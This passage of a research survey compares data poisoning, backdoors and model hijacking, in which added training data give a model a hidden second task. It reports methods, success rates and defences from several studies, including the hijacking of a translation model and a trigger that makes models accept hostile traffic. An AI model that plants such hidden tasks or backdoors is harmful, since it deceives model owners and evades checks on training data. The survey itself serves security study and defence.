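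Nassiri and colleagues included XGBoost, a widely used program that combines many decision trees, as a comparison. They trained it on the correct labels, and its accuracy stayed at 99.8%, so the comparison does not show whether conventional models resist these flips better.

Two further tests help to explain the loss. In one, the attacker could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows went into the context, and picked those most similar to the opposite class. Accuracy hardly changed, even when these rows filled 20% of the context. In the other, the researchers added a trigger pattern to the rows they mislabelled. With 20% of the CIC-IDS2017 context poisoned, both models still classified at least 99.8% of ordinary test rows correctly, but they accepted every hostile row that carried the trigger. The pattern probably let the models distinguish the mislabelled rows from the rest, so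 the wrong labels did not affect how they classified ordinary traffic.

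## Model hijacking compared with data poisoning

In model hijacking, an attacker adds training data that teach a model a second task for the attacker's use, while it still performs its intended task. Salem and colleagues, who introduced the attack in 2022, added 40,000 pictures of handwritten digits to the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10 and labelled every digit as an animal or a vehicle. The trained network classified 89.2% of ordinary test photographs correctly, half a percentage point less than a network trained without the digits. It also gave the attacker the right answer for 99% of new digits.

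Hijacking a model saves the attacker the cost of hosting one, which Salem and colleagues put at $0.11 to $2.44 an hour on Google's service in Europe. The model's owner might also be blamed for what the attacker does with it, for example if the attacker makes a public image classifier recognise faces in pornographic films.

### How the second task works

The attacker must be able to add examples to the benign set D, as in classical poisoning, but does not need to know the model's design. After training, the attacker must also be able to send the model images and see its predictions.

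A hijacked model can output only the classes of its original task, so the attacker pairs each class of the second task with one of these. Salem and colleagues paired them in order, so 0 became "airplane", 1 "automobile" and 3 "cat". When the attacker submits a 3, the model outputs "cat", which the attacker translates back into 3. The pairing can be arbitrary, but the attacker can't change it later. The second task also can't have more classes than the original one. The researchers tried to get round this limit by grouping classes and querying the model twice, but the success rate fell below 30%.

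They set four requirements for a successful hijack:

1. The model does its original task about as well as a clean model, or better.
2. The added images look like the original training images.
3. The model classifies the disguised images correctly for the second task.
4. The model does much worse on images from the second task that have no disguise.

In classical poisoning, the attacker tries to violate the first requirement. The fourth requirement keeps the second task hidden from anyone who gives the model undisguised digits. In the tests, the model classified about 10% of these digits correctly, no better than guessing.

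A separate network, the Camouflager, disguises a digit by combining it with an ordinary photograph. The result looks like the photograph, but other image networks extract features from it that resemble those of the digit. The attacker uses the Camouflager to prepare the training images, and later to disguise every digit submitted to the finished model.

The disguise hides the digit, but the label can still look wrong. The attacker pairs digits with photographs at random, so a disguised 3 may look like a ship and have the label "cat". Only about one label in ten matches its photograph by chance, and a person checking the data would find most of the others wrong. In *Vera Verto*, Zhang, Salem and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this weakness in a later version of the attack and suggest using photographs that a classifier confidently misjudges, since people may also find these hard to label.

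### The accuracy of hijacked models

Salem and colleagues compare hijacking with classical poisoning only conceptually. For comparison in their experiments, they trained a clean model and a "naive" hijack that used the second task's images without a disguise. They did not train a model on mislabelled photographs, so their experiments do not show how much the same amount of ordinary poison would have reduced accuracy.

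The table shows accuracy on clean test images for the original task. The model sorted CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, into eight groups by make-up, smile and whether the mouth was open.

| Original task | Second task | Clean model | Undisguised images added | Disguised images added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Digits | 89.7% | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| CelebA | Digits | 80.4% | 81.6% | 81.6% |
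| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 89.7% | 87.7% | 85.9% |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 80.4% | 81.6% | 84.2% |

The 40,000 added images made up 44% of the poisoned set for CIFAR-10 and half of it for CelebA. Disguising the digits lowered the attacker's success rate on the second task by at most half a percentage point. For the other two pairings, the paper gives a success rate of 73.7% in one direction and 56.8% or 58.6% in the other, but is inconsistent about which direction had the higher rate.

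Accuracy on CelebA rose in every case. Salem and colleagues suggest that the extra data regularised the network, discouraging it from fitting details of individual training images. They did not test this explanation.

Hijacking takes far more poisoned data than classical poisoning, where most experiments use a few percent. The smallest number of digit images tested was 10,000, a poisoning rate of 17%, and it worked as well as 40,000. Faces were harder to learn. Halving the number of face images to 20,000 lowered success on the second task by about ten points and raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.9% to 86.7%.

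### Why so many odd labels do so little harm

Mislabelling 40% of CIFAR-10's own photographs lowered the accuracy of image networks by about 25 points, whereas a similar share of oddly labelled digits had almost no effect on accuracy. This is largely because digits do not look like the photographs the model has to classify.

Take any ordinary photograph. Let p be the share of benign images that closely resemble it, q the share of malicious images that do, and r the poisoning rate. Benign labels outnumber malicious ones among these similar images as long as

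(1 − r) · p > r · q.

With r = 44%, this holds until q exceeds 1.25 times p. If the attacker inserted mislabelled photographs of the same kinds, q would be about equal to p, and there would be four false labels for every five benign ones. If all the false labels named the same wrong class, that class would often have a majority by chance in small groups of similar images. White digits on a black background resemble almost none of the photographs, so q is close to zero and almost all the labels in such groups are benign.

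The hijacker's labels are also consistent. Every 3 is labelled "cat", for example, so the network learns to label both cats and 3s as "cat". It can learn ten simple rules like this instead of memorising 40,000 exceptions.

Image networks may already be able to tell digits apart. In *Model for Peanuts*, Ghorbel, Bouzidi and colleagues (2024) took an unmodified network trained on ImageNet photographs and classified digits by comparing its outputs for different images. This method was almost as accurate as the best specialised models. A hijacker may therefore need to teach the network little more than which label goes with which digit.

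The disguised digits are harder to explain because they are meant to look like photographs. Their average distance from the nearest CIFAR-10 image was 0.51, compared with 0.93 for undisguised digits. They still have the features of a digit and some visible flaws, which the network can apparently use to treat them as a separate group.

A classifier that compares class averages cannot separate the two tasks in this way. Its average for "cat" would be five ninths photographs of cats and four ninths pictures of 3s. Distant points harm such a classifier most. In the earlier example, ten points at +30 reversed the two classes. A learner that could place one boundary at 0 and another at 15 would have fitted those ten points and kept its accuracy of 84.1%.

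The experiments only partly support this explanation. As expected, undisguised faces, which resemble CIFAR-10 photographs more than digits do, lowered the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by 2.0 points, while undisguised digits lowered it by only 0.5. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Hijacking Attack in Federated Learning*, found a similar pattern when they tried the 2022 attack in federated learning. Over 12 combinations of model and task, undisguised images lowered accuracy by an average of 0.1 points and disguised ones by 2.4. The researchers also think that disguised images make training harder because they look more like the original images.

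But disguised CIFAR-10 photographs raised accuracy on CelebA by 3.8 points, more than undisguised ones did. Zhang and colleagues found that disguise made a larger difference. They turned 5,000 pieces of text into images that looked like random noise and added them to the 5,000 training photographs of STL-10, which show animals and vehicles. Accuracy on ordinary photographs dropped to 46% with one set of texts and 33% with another. When they hid the same texts in ordinary-looking photographs, accuracy was 92% to 93%.

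Images that look nothing like the benign data can therefore do great harm, at least when there are few benign examples. The poisoning rate alone does not explain the collapse, because it was also 50% in the CelebA tests, where the benign set was eight times as large. The noise-like images also did little harm to models trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 photographs or MNIST's 60,000 digits, but they made up less than a tenth of the training data in those tests.

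Zhang and colleagues also tested whether hijacking depends on spare capacity, the part of a network that its original task does not need. They hijacked a simpler kind of network that classified only 53% of ordinary images correctly, and expected the attack to do badly. The attack worked well on both tasks. However, a network with low accuracy may still have spare capacity, since even a large network can do badly if its design does not suit images.

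### Poisoning, backdoors and hijacking

Salem and colleagues describe a backdoor as a special case of hijacking. A backdoor usually produces a fixed response, but a hijacked model's answer depends on what the attacker has hidden in the image, so the attacker can use the model as a working classifier.

| | Indiscriminate poisoning | Backdoor | Model hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | More errors on ordinary inputs | A chosen answer when the trigger appears | A second task for the attacker's own use |
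| Effect on utility | A fall, which is the purpose of the attack | Little or no change | Usually little change, sometimes a rise |
| Need for disguise | Only to get past checks on the training data | A small or natural-looking trigger, and sometimes correct labels | High, because the added images come from an unrelated task |
| What the owner would notice | Lower accuracy on trusted test data | Nothing on clean test data; strange answers to inputs with the trigger | Nothing on clean test data; perhaps odd images in the training set or among users' queries |

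A trusted test set is therefore good for detecting indiscriminate poisoning but almost useless for detecting hijacking. Even an owner with a clean model for comparison would find it hard to notice the 0.5-point drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Salem and colleagues tried passing each image through a network trained to remove noise before classifying it. This cut the attack's success on the disguised digits from 99% to 11.1%, but it also reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs by 37.2 points, far more than the attack itself had. They also considered rejecting images based on the model's uncertainty, but this was similar for disguised and ordinary images, so many legitimate users would have been blocked. Inspecting the training data looks more promising, because many labels do not match their photographs.

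### Later attacks that add training data

In *Two-in-One* (2023), Si, Backes and colleagues extended hijacking to models that produce text. They made an English-to-German translation model also judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. The attacker splits common German words, such as articles and prepositions, into two lists. The attacker then translates the reviews with a public translator and edits the results so that positive reviews contain more words from one list and negative reviews more from the other. After training, the attacker submits an unaltered English review and checks which list's words appear more often in the translation.

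The hijacked translation model judged 84.6% of reviews correctly, compared with 94.4% for a model trained only to judge them. Translation quality hardly changed. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 28.47 to 28.16, and it rose slightly when the model was hijacked for two other tasks. The attack did more harm to a model that continues news articles. Its perplexity rose from 12.66 to 14.05, which means it became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, and it judged only 67.5% of reviews correctly.

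Zhang and colleagues hid the features of sentences in photographs. With 5,000 such images, they made image classifiers sort Chinese news articles into five topics with a success rate of 94% to 95%. Accuracy on the original task fell by less than two percentage points. The success rate was about the same whether the images made up 8% of the training data, as with MNIST, or 50%, as with STL-10. The number of malicious images may therefore matter more than their share, as it did for backdoors in language models, but these training sets were all small.

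*Osmosis Distillation* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) made the attack work with far fewer images. The attacker publishes a distilled dataset, a small synthetic set meant to replace a much larger one, and victims use it to adapt a pretrained network. With 50 images per class, the hijacked models succeeded on more than 96% of second-task images when there were ten classes and at least 64% when there were 100.

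The hijacked networks' accuracy on the original task was within 1.52 percentage points of a clean model's. But the clean model had also been trained on a distilled set, and distillation lowers accuracy. The hijacked networks classified about 64% to 68% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, whereas networks trained on the full set often exceed 90%. Victims can weaken the attack by adding real images, but success on the second task fell sharply only when real images made up more than 70% of the training data.

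### Control of training, or no access at all

In *CAMH*, He, Chen and colleagues (2024) assumed that the attacker trains the whole model, either for a client or to publish it online. Unlike a model trained on indiscriminately poisoned data, a hijacked model can pass the client's accuracy test. The attacker secretly keeps an extra layer that converts the model's scores into answers for the second task. The second task can therefore have more classes than the original one, but the attacker has to see the model's scores, not just its final answer.

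The hijacked models kept about 98% or more of their clean accuracy. For example, a traffic-sign classifier that also learned to read house numbers lost about half a percentage point. He and colleagues also repeated the 2022 attack, using their own version of its program. When they used 20,000 disguised photographs of house numbers to try to hijack a classifier of handwritten digits, the attack did no better than guessing, and accuracy on the original digits stayed close to normal.

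The 2022 attack also failed in the federated learning tests by Li and colleagues. The tests had 50 participants, one of them malicious, and five took part in each round. The attacker poisoned the shared model at round 150, but later updates from honest participants removed most of the effect. By round 200, the attack's success rate on the second task was between 5% and 22%.

Li and colleagues therefore designed an attack, HijackFL, that does not tamper with the model. The attacker trains honestly, then uses the local copy of the model to compute a pattern for each digit. When the attacker mixes a digit's pattern with a picture of that digit, the shared model assigns the picture to the class paired with the digit. To read an unknown digit, the attacker tries all the patterns and takes the most confident answer. This worked for 92.75% of digits on a CIFAR-10 model. Accuracy on photographs did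 not change, because the attacker had sent only honest updates.

The attack by Ghorbel and colleagues does not require the attacker to take part in training. The attacker has at least one labelled example of each class in the second task and runs these examples through the finished model. To classify a new image, the attacker runs it through the same model and finds the example with the most similar output. With two networks trained only to recognise emotions, the attack identified the person in more than 60% of images of 40 people who were not in the training data, compared with 2.5% by guessing. The attack was less successful at other tasks. With models trained to estimate age, it identified a person's gender correctly in at most 63% of cases, compared with 50% by guessing.

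HijackFL and the method of Ghorbel and colleagues involve no poisoning, so a developer cannot prevent them by checking the training data. The table compares one test of each attack.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Original task | Second task | Loss of utility | Success on second task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salem and colleagues | Adds training images | Photographs | Digits | 0.5 points | 99% |
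| Si and colleagues | Adds training texts | News topics | Film reviews | 0.05 points | 91% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Adds training images | Photographs | News topics | Under 2 points | 94% |
| Shi and colleagues | Supplies a distilled training set | Photographs | Digits | At most 1.5 points | Over 96% |
| He and colleagues | Trains the model | Traffic signs | House numbers | 0.5 points | 90% |
| Li and colleagues | Takes part honestly in federated learning | Photographs | Digits | None | 93% |
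| Ghorbel and colleagues | Queries the finished model | Emotions | Identity of 40 people | None | Over 60% |
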